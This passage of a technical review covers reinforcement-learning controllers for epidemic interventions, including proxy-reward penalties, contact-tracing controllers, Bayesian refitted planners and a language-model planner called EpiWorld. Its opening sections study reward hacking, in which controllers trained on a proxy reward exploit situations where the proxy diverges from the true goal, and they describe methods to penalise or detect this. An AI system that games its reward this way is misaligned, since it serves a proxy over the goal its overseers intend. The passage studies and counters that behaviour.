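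A controller trained on a proxy reward can fail even when the epidemic stays the same, because training itself leads it into situations where the proxy is wrong. In a transfer failure, by contrast, the city or pathogen changes and the controller's rule no longer suits it. Measuring transfer loss could miss the proxy fault, because a controller trained in the target city on the same proxy would exploit it too. If that local controller exploited the proxy more effectively, the transfer loss measured by the true reward could even be negative. Retraining on the same proxy would not help. Both problems can occur together when a faster pathogen brings a frozen controller into situations where the proxy and the true goal disagree, although they agreed throughout its training.

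### Keeping the controller near familiar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise a controller for reaching situations that are rare under the reference controller. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence. If a situation has a share p under the reference controller and q under the new one, then

χ² = Σ (q − p)²/p

and training maximises

average proxy reward − σ_P √(1 − r²) √χ²

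In the invented example, χ² is 11.9 after training on the proxy, and 11.5 of that comes from the restricted days with few infections. The penalty is 4.28, three times the gain in proxy reward, so this controller has a net loss under the new training objective. A more cautious controller, with shares of 75%, 22% and 3%, gains 0.79 in proxy reward with a penalty of only 0.41. Its true reward also improves, from −3.12 to −2.43.

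They proved that this objective gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

(gain in T)/σ_T ≥ (1/r) [ (gain in P)/σ_P − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

For the cautious controller, the guaranteed gain is 0.50 and the actual gain is 0.69. The guarantee holds only if the controller enters only situations that the reference controller also enters. This condition can rule out a better strategy just because no government has tried it.

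In the pandemic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues trained five controllers with each method and reported the median true reward:

| Controller | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalised for unfamiliar states | −10.24 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalised for unfamiliar actions | −12.20 |
| Reference controller | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −29.57 |

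Training on the proxy alone made the result 2.4 times as bad as the reference controller's. The best penalty on unfamiliar states, which used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of χ², prevented that and closed 21% of the gap between the reference controller and one trained on the true reward. The best χ² version scored −10.68. A penalty on unfamiliar actions achieved almost nothing. Small changes in daily decisions can add up to a very different outbreak, and a penalty on actions does not measure their effect on the outbreak.

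The remedy therefore avoids disaster but misses most of the possible improvement. Its results also depend on the strength of the penalty. With the KL version, one strength gave a median of −10.60, and half that strength gave −58.08, which is worse than no penalty. The χ² version was less sensitive to strength, and its median beat the reference controller at six of the seven strengths tested. But the figures in the table are for the strength that gave the best true reward, which a health ministry with only a proxy could not have identified in this way.

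A ministry would also have to repeat the exercise for a new disease, because how often each situation arises depends on the epidemic as well as on the controller's rule. Even with the same reference controller, the situations that count as familiar would differ between measles and COVID-19.

### Later work on the same simulator

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that this remedy still relies on one particular proxy. They train the controller against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. With the proxy rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, this changes the penalty weight from √(1 − r²) to √(1 − r²)/r. The weight rises only from 0.44 to 0.48 at r = 0.9, but from 0.95 to 3.2 at r = 0.3, so a controller with a poor proxy has to stay much closer to the reference. They report better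 worst-case rewards than the earlier method across five environments. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities also shows which weights would do the most damage, and officials could check whether those weights are plausible.

Another approach is to correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a controller trained on the proxy and a reference controller. An evaluator sees pairs of simulated runs, one from each controller, and picks the better one. A neural network learns from these choices a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats. The method favours lowering rewards that are too high and leaves the rest of the proxy alone. In the invented example, it would be enough to lower the proxy reward for restricted days with few infections from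 −2 to −12.

In tests that included the pandemic simulator, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learn a whole reward from scratch. A program made the comparisons, choosing according to the known true reward with some random error. Real officials may disagree about whether an early lockdown was worth it, and averaging their answers would not settle the dispute. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defines two true rewards for the same pandemic task. For each, it provides a detailed description and a vaguer one, of the kind a stakeholder could reasonably be expected to give.

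Pan and colleagues instead tried to detect controllers that exploit the proxy. They took a small network as a trusted controller and measured how differently each of 13 others would act in the same situations. One of the researchers had labelled six of the 13 as problematic and seven as acceptable, which gives 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable controller. A detector based on the average difference in behaviour gave the problematic controller the higher score in only 19 pairs, slightly worse than guessing. A detector based on the range between the smallest and largest daily differences did so in 37. One possible reason is that the controllers agree on most days and disagree sharply on a few. If so, an investigator should look in the log for the days of greatest disagreement with a trusted rule. The sample is too small to show which detector would work best on other controllers.

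### Infections that the controller cannot see

Even with the right reward, a controller may lack information about who is infected. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Cluster-Level Optimization of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in contact tracing. In its simulator, one person with COVID-19 exposes between 2 and 40 contacts. Tracing starts on day 3 of a 30-day period, and each day from then on the controller decides whether to test or quarantine each contact. Tests miss 29% of infections, and results take a day.

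Infected people who develop symptoms are infectious for two days before symptoms appear and five days after, and 20% of infected people never develop any. If everyone is equally infectious, θ, the share of transmission from people without symptoms, is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7, or about 43%, which is within the range Fraser and colleagues estimated for influenza. Quarantining people the day after symptoms appear leaves one more infectious day uncontrolled for each person with symptoms, so about 54% of all infectious days should be uncontrolled. In the experiment, 57% were.

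Because of superspreading, one contact's illness is evidence that the others may be infected too. About 11% of the original cases are highly infectious, with 24.4 times the usual 3% chance of infecting a contact. If these are the risks of a single exposure, a contact has an 11% chance of infection before anyone shows symptoms. If another contact of the same person then falls ill, the original case is probably a superspreader, leaving aside other causes of the symptoms, and the first contact's chance of infection rises to 56%. A controller that considers each contact separately would miss this increase.

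Peng and colleagues score a rule by its cost per contact: the number of days on which an infectious person is not isolated, plus α for every day an uninfected person spends in quarantine, plus a charge for every test. When quarantine always works and no tests are available, the best rule is simple. Quarantining a contact whose chance of being infectious is p has an expected cost of α(1 − p), and not doing so costs p, so the controller should quarantine when

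p > α/(1 + α)

With α = 0.2, the threshold is 17%, so the contact in the example should stay free at p = 11% and go into quarantine at p = 56%. Estimating p is harder than applying the threshold.

PPO alone did not learn to do this. The table gives the cost per contact when α and the charge for a test are both 0.1.

| Rule | Cost per contact |
|---|---|
| PPO with a separate infection predictor | 1.10 |
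| Threshold on predicted infection, no tests | 1.31 |
| Quarantine people with symptoms | 1.34 |
| Quarantine everyone | 2.15 |
| PPO alone | 2.45 |
| Quarantine nobody | 2.49 |

PPO alone was barely better than doing nothing, and it did worse than the symptom rule in all nine combinations of penalties that Peng and colleagues tried. It could learn who had been infected only from the reward, which arrives after the decision and combines several penalties. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict infections directly, using simulated outbreaks in which the true infections are known, and gave its estimates to PPO. With the combined controller, infectious people spent 0.46 days per contact outside quarantine, compared with 2.48 days when no one was quarantined.

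The controller was still not optimal. When needless quarantine carried a small penalty and testing a large one, a version that was not allowed to test did better, scoring 0.99 compared with 1.13 (lower is better). An optimal controller would do at least as well with the option to test, since it could choose not to use it. Peng and colleagues attribute the problem to unstable training.

The same controller works for clusters of any size, because its input describes one contact and summarises the others. Its results were similar for 4, 8, 16 and 32 contacts, all within the training range. Peng and colleagues did not test it on a disease with a different incubation period or a different share of infections without symptoms. The predictor learned both from the simulator, so such a disease would distort its estimates of p, and even a correct threshold would then produce wrong decisions.

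This fault is hard to see in the original log because each decision looks reasonable given the data available that day. Adding the dates of infection later shows that quarantine orders began near the end of people's infectious periods, and that many infections came from contacts the controller had not quarantined. If a controller closes schools or restricts travel, its measures would follow reported cases closely but lag well behind the reconstructed infections.

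### Data that depend on the measures

Peng and colleagues' tests always miss the same share of infections. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, argue that real surveillance is not so stable, because a measure can change the data as well as the epidemic. They write the observation at time t as a random draw

o_t ~ Ω(o_t | x_t, a_{t−1})

where x_t is the true state of the epidemic, a_{t−1} is the previous measure, and Ω describes how testing and reporting turn the state into data. Simulators usually omit a_{t−1} from this expression.

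Suppose that schools test their pupils, so that testing across the city finds 40% of infections while schools are open but only 20% after they close. From the week before the closure to the week after, infections rise from 1,000 to 1,200, but reported cases fall from 400 to 240. The controller would treat the closure as effective. A controller that refits its model to the reports would make the same mistake unless the model included the change in testing. Either controller might then rely on school closures in the next wave.

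The log would contain two clues. Reported cases would fall within days of the closure, although a real drop in infections takes a week or more to show up in case reports. Hospital admissions, which do not depend on tests in schools, would keep rising.

Inaccurate survey answers can also mislead a controller. Memon and colleagues cite a Kenyan study in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% were not complying. In their own small simulation, people misreported vaccination and mask use, so the authorities overestimated compliance and responded too weakly. The more people misreported, the longer the reproduction number took to fall below 1.

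Reporting delays also differ between places. Memon and colleagues tracked reports of influenza-like illness in several Latin American countries, where early counts are corrected for weeks, and found that the counts settled quickly in some countries and slowly in others. Suppose a controller is trained where the first figure contains 90% of the final count, and is then used in a country where it contains 50%. Every outbreak would appear at 56% of the size the controller expects. If infections grow at 0.1 per day, a rule that responds to a fixed number of cases would act about six days late, even if the disease and the population were identical.

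Their paper is mainly a conceptual argument, and its case studies illustrate the problem but don't measure how much it would reduce a trained controller's performance. One could measure this by training one controller in a simulator with constant testing and another in a simulator where closures reduce testing, then comparing how both perform in the second simulator.

### When people respond differently

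Compliance can determine whether a measure works. In the training example at the start, a lockdown lowers β from 0.30 to 0.08, with γ = 0.1, and infections shrink by 2% a day. If people make only half the expected reduction in contacts, β is 0.19 and infections grow by 9% a day. Infections fall only if people make at least 91% of the expected reduction. A controller trained with full compliance would not have trained on lockdowns under which infections keep rising.

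During a lockdown, lower compliance and a more contagious variant look the same in the log because both make cases grow faster than before. Only the variant also speeds up growth when there are no restrictions, so an investigator should compare growth under each measure separately. Mobile-phone data on travel could help to distinguish the two causes sooner.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, tested whether a learned model of compliance remains valid as time passes. SL-BiLEM forecasts cases and estimates the effects of measures. It doesn't choose measures, so the test concerns a model of behaviour and not a controller. It is an SEIR model whose transmission rate is a product:

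β_eff = β₀ × m_policy × m_media × m_comp

β₀ is the rate with no response, and the other factors, each between 0 and 1, represent official measures, news coverage and compliance. The model learns the compliance factor from case counts under three constraints. Compliance may not fall when perceived risk rises, it has to change smoothly, and it can change only by a limited amount from one day to the next.

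Wang and colleagues learned compliance in one period from COVID-19 surveillance data in Illinois schools, then used it to forecast a later period. They compared the forecast errors with those of a model calibrated on the later period.

| Compliance factor | Increase in forecast error |
|---|---|
| Learned a short time before | 20% |
| Learned a longer time before | 58% |
| Left out | 132% |

An outdated model of behaviour was still much better than none, and even the older one avoided more than half of the error caused by ignoring compliance. But the test kept the same place and disease throughout, so moving to a new city could well cause larger errors. It also used only 47 observations from one school district, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

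In SL-BiLEM, compliance depends on current risk and the strictness of measures but not on how long restrictions have lasted, so the model cannot represent people who comply less because they are tired of months of rules. This limitation could matter more over longer periods. It may explain some of the increase from 20% to 58%, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

They also tested how well models trained only on periods with advisory-level measures could forecast an epidemic under a strict lockdown. SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53%. The error of a temporal convolutional network, a purely data-driven method, rose by 1,142%, although it had been the most accurate model under familiar conditions. A controller trained in a simulator built from such a network would learn from forecasts that are least reliable for the measures with the largest effects.

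Forecast errors do not necessarily lead to bad decisions. When Wang and colleagues changed β₀ by 20%, the estimated effect of a measure changed by up to 114%, but the ranking of the measures stayed the same in 95% of runs.

*Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025) presents ContagionRL, a simulator in which the learner is a single citizen rather than a government. The learner moves across a grid among people who follow fixed or random patterns. At each step it chooses where to go and how strictly to follow precautions such as wearing a mask, and the episode ends early if it becomes infected. The disease and the other people stay the same when the reward changes, so different rewards can be compared directly.

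Rakhshandehroo and Coombs tried five rewards. The simplest gives a constant bonus for each step without infection. The most elaborate treats other people, especially infected ones, as sources of a repelling force and rewards movement in the direction of the combined push. This reward consistently produced the best results across different infection rates, population densities and movement patterns. Removing parts of it showed that guidance about direction and an explicit incentive to take precautions were both critical. The constant bonus expresses the goal of staying uninfected just as well, but it can still train badly because it gives the learner little guidance on how to reach that goal.

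They also limited how far the individual could see. An infectious person outside that radius does not appear in the observations, so the best move can depend on people the individual cannot see. They conclude that the reward, the available information and the predictability of other people's movements all affect what the individual learns.

The individual learned to follow precautions as strictly as possible under every reward that worked. None of the five rewards penalises this, although real people lose income, company and comfort by following precautions. A government's controller trained on a population of such individuals would be trained without people who weigh those losses against the risk of infection, or who stop complying when the risk seems low.

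## Experiments with controllers built to adapt

A health authority facing a new outbreak does not know how fast the pathogen spreads, how well people will comply or how much each measure will achieve. Designers can prepare a controller for this uncertainty in two ways. They can train it beforehand on many possible outbreaks, which gives a frozen controller. Or they can have it estimate the current outbreak's characteristics as data arrive and replan from each new estimate, which gives a refitted controller.

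### Training on many possible outbreaks

In domain randomisation, the designer chooses a range for each disease parameter, such as an R0 between 1.5 and 5 and an infectious period between 4 and 12 days. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a value from each range and keeps it until the episode ends. The controller does not observe these values. Training optimises the controller's average reward over the draws. The designer keeps some values out of training to test interpolation or extrapolation.

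Training on too wide a range of R0 values can make the controller overcautious. Suppose it has no memory and must choose between two measures. The mild one halves transmission and carries a penalty of 10, while the strict one cuts transmission by 90% and carries a penalty of 40. An outbreak that escapes control adds a further penalty of 100. The mild measure contains any pathogen with an R0 below 2, and R0 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the training range.

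| Training range of R0 | Outbreaks that escape the mild measure | Average cost, mild | Average cost, strict | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 2.2 | 20% | 30 | 40 | Mild |
| 1.2 to 5.2 | 80% | 90 | 40 | Strict |

Against a pathogen with an R0 of 1.4, the controller trained on the wider range incurs a penalty of 40 when 10 would have been enough. Training worked correctly, since the strict measure is the better single choice for that range. If the range also extended far above an R0 of 10, where neither measure works, doing nothing would be better in many episodes.

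A controller that must handle a wide range of pathogens can lower the cost of its measures by remembering earlier reports. It can start with the strict measure and relax it once the reports suggest a mild pathogen. If that takes a tenth of the outbreak, the cost is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, compared with 40 for keeping the strict measure throughout.

Du, Yu and Kong (2025), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Observability Markov Decision Processes*, study pandemic control when each parameter is given as an interval that changes over time, with no probabilities for the values inside it. A designer therefore has to add probabilities, as domain randomisation does, or plan for the worst value, which is even more cautious. Guo and colleagues' runs with a random R0 also covered a range of diseases, though perhaps the same range as in training. The noise in Akrout and colleagues' experiments,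 which ended in permanent lockdown, did not change the disease.

Researchers sometimes call a controller adaptive because it responds to the latest figures, even if it was trained on only one disease. In *Real-time responses to epidemics*, Gemignani, d'Onofrio and colleagues (2026) call their controller closed-loop in this sense. Each week, a DQN takes the state of a simulated COVID-19 epidemic in Italy as input and selects whether to isolate none, 25%, 50% or 75% of the population. Depending on how heavily the researchers weighted economic costs, the trained networks did anything from nearly eliminating the virus to almost nothing. The controller is frozen because it neither updates its network nor re-estimates the disease during the outbreak.

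Gemignani and colleagues tested the controller on 25 outbreaks that began with between 1 and 100 exposed people, instead of the standard 10. Changing the starting number mostly shifts the early epidemic forwards or backwards in time. Lower adherence would have been a harder test. Their model multiplies transmission by (1 − θL)², where L is the share of people told to isolate and θ is adherence, fixed at 70%. The other parameters imply an R0 of about 1.95. Telling half the population to isolate therefore lowers the reproduction number to 0.82. At 40% adherence it would be 1.25, and only the strictest level of isolation would bring it below 1.

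The network also receives the numbers of exposed and presymptomatic people, which no health authority can count directly. Gemignani and colleagues leave the comparison with threshold rules to future work.

### Estimating the outbreak and planning again

A refitted controller starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what its designers believe about the disease before seeing local data. The program uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with new data, producing a distribution called the posterior. It then uses a simulator to find the control rule that does best under the posterior, applies that rule for about a week, and repeats the process.

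The planning step can use model predictive control instead of reinforcement learning. This method plans ahead, carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. *A Learning-Based Model Predictive Control Framework for Real-Time SIR Epidemic Mitigation*, by She, Sundaram and Paré, uses it to set the amount of daily testing while learning the parameters of an SIR model. The goal is to keep infections below a limit with as few tests as possible.

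Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, built a planner for six Chinese cities. It chooses among three levels of measures: few or no official restrictions, a public-health emergency response, and closed-off management. It uses a stochastic SIR model, in which the number of new infections on a day at level j in a city of M people follows a Poisson distribution with mean βⱼ S I/M. The planner estimates the three infection rates βⱼ and the recovery rate γ from all six cities together, then plans for each city separately.

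The priors for β₁ and γ come from SARS. Their means are β₁ = 0.259 and γ = 0.082 per day, which gives an R0 of about 3.2. Wan and colleagues assumed that levels 2 and 3 would reduce the infection rate by 80% and 90%. The prior for each βⱼ is a gamma distribution with two parameters, aⱼ and bⱼ, and its mean is aⱼ/bⱼ. New data change them as follows:

aⱼ ← aⱼ + new infections on days at level j

bⱼ ← bⱼ + sum of S I/M over the same days

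(The formula in the paper uses the next day's I in the second line, but the model implies the same day's.)

While nearly everyone is susceptible, the sum in the second line is the number of infectious person-days. The SARS prior for β₁ has a = 517.41 and b = 2,000, so it carries as much weight as 517 infections observed over 2,000 infectious person-days.

Suppose the new pathogen is faster than SARS, with a true β₁ of 0.40 and the same recovery rate. A city without measures starts with 27 infectious people. In the first week it accumulates 700 infectious person-days and 280 new infections, and the estimate becomes

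β₁ = (517.41 + 280)/(2,000 + 700) = 0.295

| | Infectious person-days | New infections | Estimate of β₁ | Infectious people at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS prior | 2,000 | 517 | 0.259 | 27 |
| First week | 700 | 280 | 0.295 | 250 |
| Second week | 6,500 | 2,600 | 0.369 | 2,300 |

After one week, the estimate has moved about a quarter of the way from the prior to the true value, and after two weeks it has moved almost four fifths of the way. By then the outbreak has grown 85-fold. Faster outbreaks provide data faster only because they infect more people.

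The data also arrive nine days late, because the program counts the people infectious on a given day as the cases confirmed over the following nine days. The first week's figures would be complete on day 16, when about 4,400 people would be infectious if the city had not acted. The slow estimate may do little harm here, because a disease as severe as SARS already calls for early restrictions, but it would be more dangerous with a prior taken from a mild disease.

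Evidence that the pathogen is faster also does not change the planner's estimates for the other two levels, because the priors are independent. Before the city has tried level 2, the planner's estimate of β₂ is still 0.052, at which infections would halve in about 23 days. If level 2 really cuts transmission by 80%, the true β₂ for this pathogen is 0.08 and infections would barely fall. The planner would correct its estimate only after the city had imposed level 2 and collected data.

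Each week, the planner chooses two thresholds for the number of infectious people, one at which a city should move to level 2 and one at which it should move to level 3. It simulates 100 futures for each pair in a grid of candidates and picks the pair that minimizes infections and lost economic output combined. Wan and colleagues also tried a DQN in place of the thresholds.

The simulations use the posterior, but according to the pseudocode they draw new infection rates for every simulated day. This makes the future look more certain than it is. An error of 0.01 per day in the growth rate, lasting 100 days, changes the size of an outbreak by a factor of 2.7. If the error is redrawn daily, the errors mostly cancel out and the typical change is about 10%. Drawing one set of rates for each simulated future, as domain randomisation does, would avoid the problem.

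### What the tests held out

Wan and colleagues first checked the model's forecasts. They fitted it to data up to 26 January 2020, day 12 of their records, and predicted confirmed cases up to 13 May under the measures each city actually took. The 99% prediction bands usually contained the observed counts.

They also ran a leave-one-out check. For each city, they fitted the model to data from the other five up to 15 March and predicted the total number of cases in the city left out. The average error was 18%, which is evidence that infection rates estimated in some of these cities carry over to another. But the check tested a forecast, not a controller, and a planner in late January would not have had the next seven weeks of data from the other cities.

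Wan and colleagues tested the planner itself in simulation. Each city started on day 12 with its real history, and the planner made weekly decisions up to day 120. The simulation used the planner's own model equations, with infection rates estimated from the same six cities' data up to day 61. The test therefore included later data that were new to the planner, but no new cities or form of epidemic. On day 12, the planner's estimate of β₁, the rate of transmission without measures, was about 0.29, compared with 0.25 in the simulation. The SARS prior of 0.259 was even closer, so it needed little correction. In these simulations, the planner generally outperformed the fixed rules and the cities' actual measures.

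Another test changed the simulated disease to 2009 H1N1 influenza, with an R0 of about 1.4, and kept the other settings. If those settings included the SARS priors, the planner's initial estimate of R0 was more than twice the true value. The planner still performed best overall, but simple rules based on the previous day's new cases did nearly as well as some of its plans. A rule that always suppressed the outbreak became relatively more expensive, as expected for a disease that stops growing after only a 29% cut in transmission.

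Wan and colleagues then added an exposed group to the simulation, with an average of seven days between infection and infectiousness, while the planner kept using its SIR model. The planner did slightly worse but still beat the fixed rules. This shows some tolerance of a wrong model, but the change also slowed the outbreak. With β₁ at 0.25 and the prior's recovery rate, adding the exposed group cuts early growth from 0.17 to 0.08 per day. Neither test used a disease that was harder to contain than expected under the planner's priors, which is the situation in the worked update.

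In a sensitivity analysis, Wan and colleagues varied the assumed reporting delay and effects of levels 2 and 3. They found that the priors mattered little in the long run because data soon outweighed them. This is less reassuring about the first decisions, because the reported uncertainty in β₁ on day 12 corresponds to roughly 2,400 infectious person-days of evidence, of which 2,000 came from the SARS prior.

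### Learned planners against refitted thresholds

A refitted controller can beat a fixed rule simply because it has better estimates. To test whether reinforcement learning adds anything, researchers must give a threshold rule the same estimates and choose its thresholds again at each decision. Wan and colleagues' two versions allow this comparison. The DQN did slightly better than the refitted thresholds in some cases, but the overall difference was not large, so most of the benefit came from refitting and planning, which both versions did. A health ministry could also read and question two thresholds more easily than a network.

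Iannucci and colleagues found a clearer advantage for Q-learning over refitted bed thresholds when restrictions carried a high cost, and Q-learning's rewards also varied less over ten repetitions. (They describe Wan and colleagues' planner as working offline from a fixed posterior, but that planner updates its posterior at every decision.)

Part of this gap may come from how the program searched for thresholds. To save time, it searched the whole grid only at the first decision and afterwards looked near its previous choice, so a poor start could affect the rest of the run. Iannucci and colleagues attribute the larger variation to the initial thresholds. They gave both methods the same computing time, which is fair for a comparison of speed. A ministry that decides every ten days could run a longer search, and the gap might then shrink.

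Their Q-learning method also has a weakness in how it averages Q-values over plausible sets of infection rates. It calculates the values for each set as if that set's rates were correct and later decisions would suit them. The average therefore favours the action that would be best if the true rates became known immediately afterwards. It includes no value for trying a measure to learn its effect. In the earlier example with two possible worlds, this controller would do nothing at every step and never identify which world it was in.

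The English test began in August 2020, after the program had processed five months of data from the same epidemic. Iannucci and colleagues chose this start because vague priors in March would have led to unreliable early decisions. The test therefore skips the weeks when a new disease is least understood. The simulated world has the same structure as the planner, and its infection rates come from the full series of intensive-care counts up to June 2021. The planner's fixed incubation and recovery rates were also based partly on data from after August.

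At the rates given in the paper, about half of all infectious people in the model also go to intensive care, far more than in reality. To match the number of occupied beds, the model must contain far fewer infections than England had, so too few people become immune to slow the simulated epidemic. A planner tested in this model therefore never encounters a wave that ends because people have already been infected.

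Bed counts also lag behind infections, because with these rates people enter intensive care about 16 days after infection on average. An outbreak growing at 0.1 per day becomes nearly five times larger in that time, and about 13 times larger if the next decision comes ten days later. The growth rate multiplied by the 16-day delay is 1.6, roughly ten times the limit that Casella calculated for controlling an epidemic by feedback. Better estimates of infection rates can help the program predict changes before they appear in bed counts, but it will still take weeks to detect a sudden change in transmission.

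### Networks that keep learning

Wan's and Iannucci's programs update a few infection rates, whereas Yu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic epidemic control with continual learning via mass testing*, update the neural networks. They train the networks offline before the outbreak, then fine-tune them as test results arrive. Their program divides limited resources between control measures and mass testing, which provides information that is useful when important parameters are hidden.

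Training beforehand addresses the problem that made the standard Q-learning controller fail in Iannucci and colleagues' study, where it had only 30 updates to learn from scratch. Yu and colleagues add a mechanism for parallel learning and memory, intended to help the networks generalize across many environments. They report that their method identified parameters better than existing methods, and made better and more robust decisions when the pattern of spread and the visibility of the epidemic varied.

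Fine-tuning could in principle correct errors that re-estimating β cannot, such as a wrong response to falling case counts. But a network has many weights, and one outbreak provides only a few weeks of data to adjust them. The updates also have to be fast, because an outbreak may grow sevenfold in ten days. A refitted threshold rule would be a hard baseline to beat because it could use the same test results to update only a few numbers.

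### Language models that plan in a learned epidemic

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the usual simulator and the usual controller. The simulator is a world model, a neural network that learned from past data how an epidemic in each US state responds to measures. The controller is a large language model that proposes the measures. It follows fixed public-health rules, uses tools to estimate quantities such as the current reproduction number, and retrieves "lessons" from earlier simulated outbreaks. After each batch of simulations, another module checks for mistakes such as late action and writes new lessons, which adjust the settings of the estimation tools.

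Memon and colleagues trained the world model on US data from December 2020 to September 2021, which cover the Alpha and Delta waves. They tested it on the Omicron wave of January 2022 and the following eight weeks. Its log-scale error in predicting the peak was 0.414, compared with 0.339 under familiar conditions. In two other experiments, they used simulated COVID-19 and influenza and held out ten states.

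The table gives the percentage reduction in hospital admissions over eight weeks, compared with the reference policy based on past measures. For COVID-19, they also ran the same controllers in the simulator that produced the training data.

| Controller | Omicron, world model | Simulated COVID-19, world model | Simulated COVID-19, original simulator | Simulated influenza, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
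| Best reinforcement-learning rival | 37.5 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 20.9 |
| Language model without tools or lessons | 46.0 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| Language model with tools and lessons | 59.3 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 33.0 |

All six controllers ranked in the same order in the original simulator as in the world model, so the language model's lead there does not come from exploiting errors in the world model. No such check exists for the real Omicron wave. The 59.3% reduction is a prediction about measures that the states never took, from a model that learned the effects of measures during earlier waves. The language models, which include GPT-4o and GPT-5, were also trained on text written after January 2022, which may have described how the Omicron wave developed.

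The competing reinforcement-learning controllers were trained in the same world model, so their results do not show how well they would transfer. Comparing hospital admissions alone is also incomplete, because at least one competing controller was penalised for strict measures during its search.

Memon and colleagues compared the language model with a rule that uses the same estimation tools and sets the strictness of measures in proportion to the current reproduction number and severity. At similar strictness, the rule reduced hospital admissions by 21.4%, while the language model reduced them by 36.5% without lessons and 39.3% with them. This suggests that the language model timed and targeted its measures better. But Memon and colleagues did not search for the rule's best settings each week, as Wan's and Iannucci's programs do for their thresholds, so the experiment does not show that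 a language model beats a refitted threshold rule.

How quickly the system adapts depends on which part has to change. The world model uses the last three weeks of data, and the estimation tools can detect faster growth within about a week. The lessons come from simulated outbreaks, so a new variant affects them only as far as the world model can already reproduce it.

The lessons transferred well between similar outbreaks. Those from California and New York reduced hospital admissions in held-out states by a further 9.0%, compared with the language model alone, and helped in all 12 repetitions. Lessons from the Omicron model had the opposite effect when Memon and colleagues applied them to a simulated first wave:

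| State | Hospital admissions per 100,000 without lessons | With Omicron lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| Minnesota | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Nevada | 57.7 | 74.8 |
| South Carolina | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Washington | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| Average | 35.3 | 39.6 |

The average rose by 12.1%, mostly because of Nevada. Without Nevada, it would have risen by 3.6%. Five states are too few to predict the usual loss, but Nevada's result shows that the loss can be large.

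Memon and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that stricter measures added little during Omicron, so the lessons lowered the expected effect of measures, which led to a weak response in a population with no immunity. The second is that the Omicron model predicted too many hospital admissions, and the lessons corrected for that. The first-wave model predicted too few, so the same correction made its error worse. If the second explanation is right, the lessons describe a fault in one simulator more than they describe epidemics, and they could mislead a controller even against the same disease. Memon and colleagues now build a separate set of lessons for each setting, so a new disease needs its own world model before it can have any lessons.

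## Tests on recorded epidemics and use at Greece's borders

In a simulator, a controller faces only the difficulties that the simulator's designers included. Recorded epidemics don't have this limit, but they show only what followed the measures that governments chose. If a government closed its schools in March and a controller would have waited until April, there is no record of the epidemic that would have followed the later closure. Any score for the controller therefore depends partly on a model of that epidemic.

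### Scoring a controller against a record

Researchers usually test a controller by replaying a recorded epidemic. They fit an epidemic model to the record, start it from a real situation and run it forward under the controller's measures, as Iannucci and colleagues did with England's intensive-care counts.

Replay is reliable only for measures that governments used often and in comparable situations. Governments tend to impose strict measures when an outbreak is already bad, so the measures can appear to make outbreaks worse. Suppose infections are growing at 0.20 per day in some countries, which then lock down and slow the growth to 0.05. In other countries, infections grow at 0.02 per day and governments do nothing. A model that ignores the different starting conditions would associate lockdowns with faster growth. If no government locked down early, the record contains no evidence about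 early lockdowns, and the forecast for a controller that imposes one depends entirely on the equations the researchers assumed.

Importance weighting replaces the model of the epidemic with a model of how governments choose. It scores the controller on the actual results of governments that happened to act as the controller would have, and gives more weight to those whose choices were unusual. The weight of one country's record is a product over all its weeks:

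w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation in week t, and aₜ is the measure the government took. π is the probability that the controller would choose that measure, and b is the probability that a government in that situation would. The controller's estimated score is w times the total reward, averaged over countries.

Most trained controllers always choose the same measure in a given situation, so π is either 1 or 0, and one week of disagreement removes a country from the estimate. If governments had an even chance of agreeing with the controller each week, about one record in a million would agree for 20 weeks, and that record would receive a weight of about a million. With only about 200 countries, the estimate would almost certainly be zero. The weights are also wrong if ministers acted on information missing from the data, such as early warnings from hospitals.

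"Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches by using the weighted records to correct the epidemic model's errors. They can't correct those errors in situations where no government acted as the controller would have.

### Controllers trained on national records

In *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic*, Kwak, Ling and Hui (2021) trained a controller on the records of 216 countries and territories from 21 January to 15 November 2020. Every three days it chooses one of three levels of lockdown and one of three levels of travel restriction. The reward penalises accelerating infections and deaths and favours accelerating recoveries, with infections given double weight. It does not penalise lockdowns or travel restrictions.

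The algorithm is a variant of the DQN. An ordinary DQN tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. In a simulator, the controller would try such an action and discover the mistake, but a controller that learns from a fixed record never can. Kwak and colleagues therefore used a double network, in which one network picks the next action and another estimates its value:

target = r + δ Q₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

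This reduces overestimation, though both networks still learn from the same record and share its gaps.

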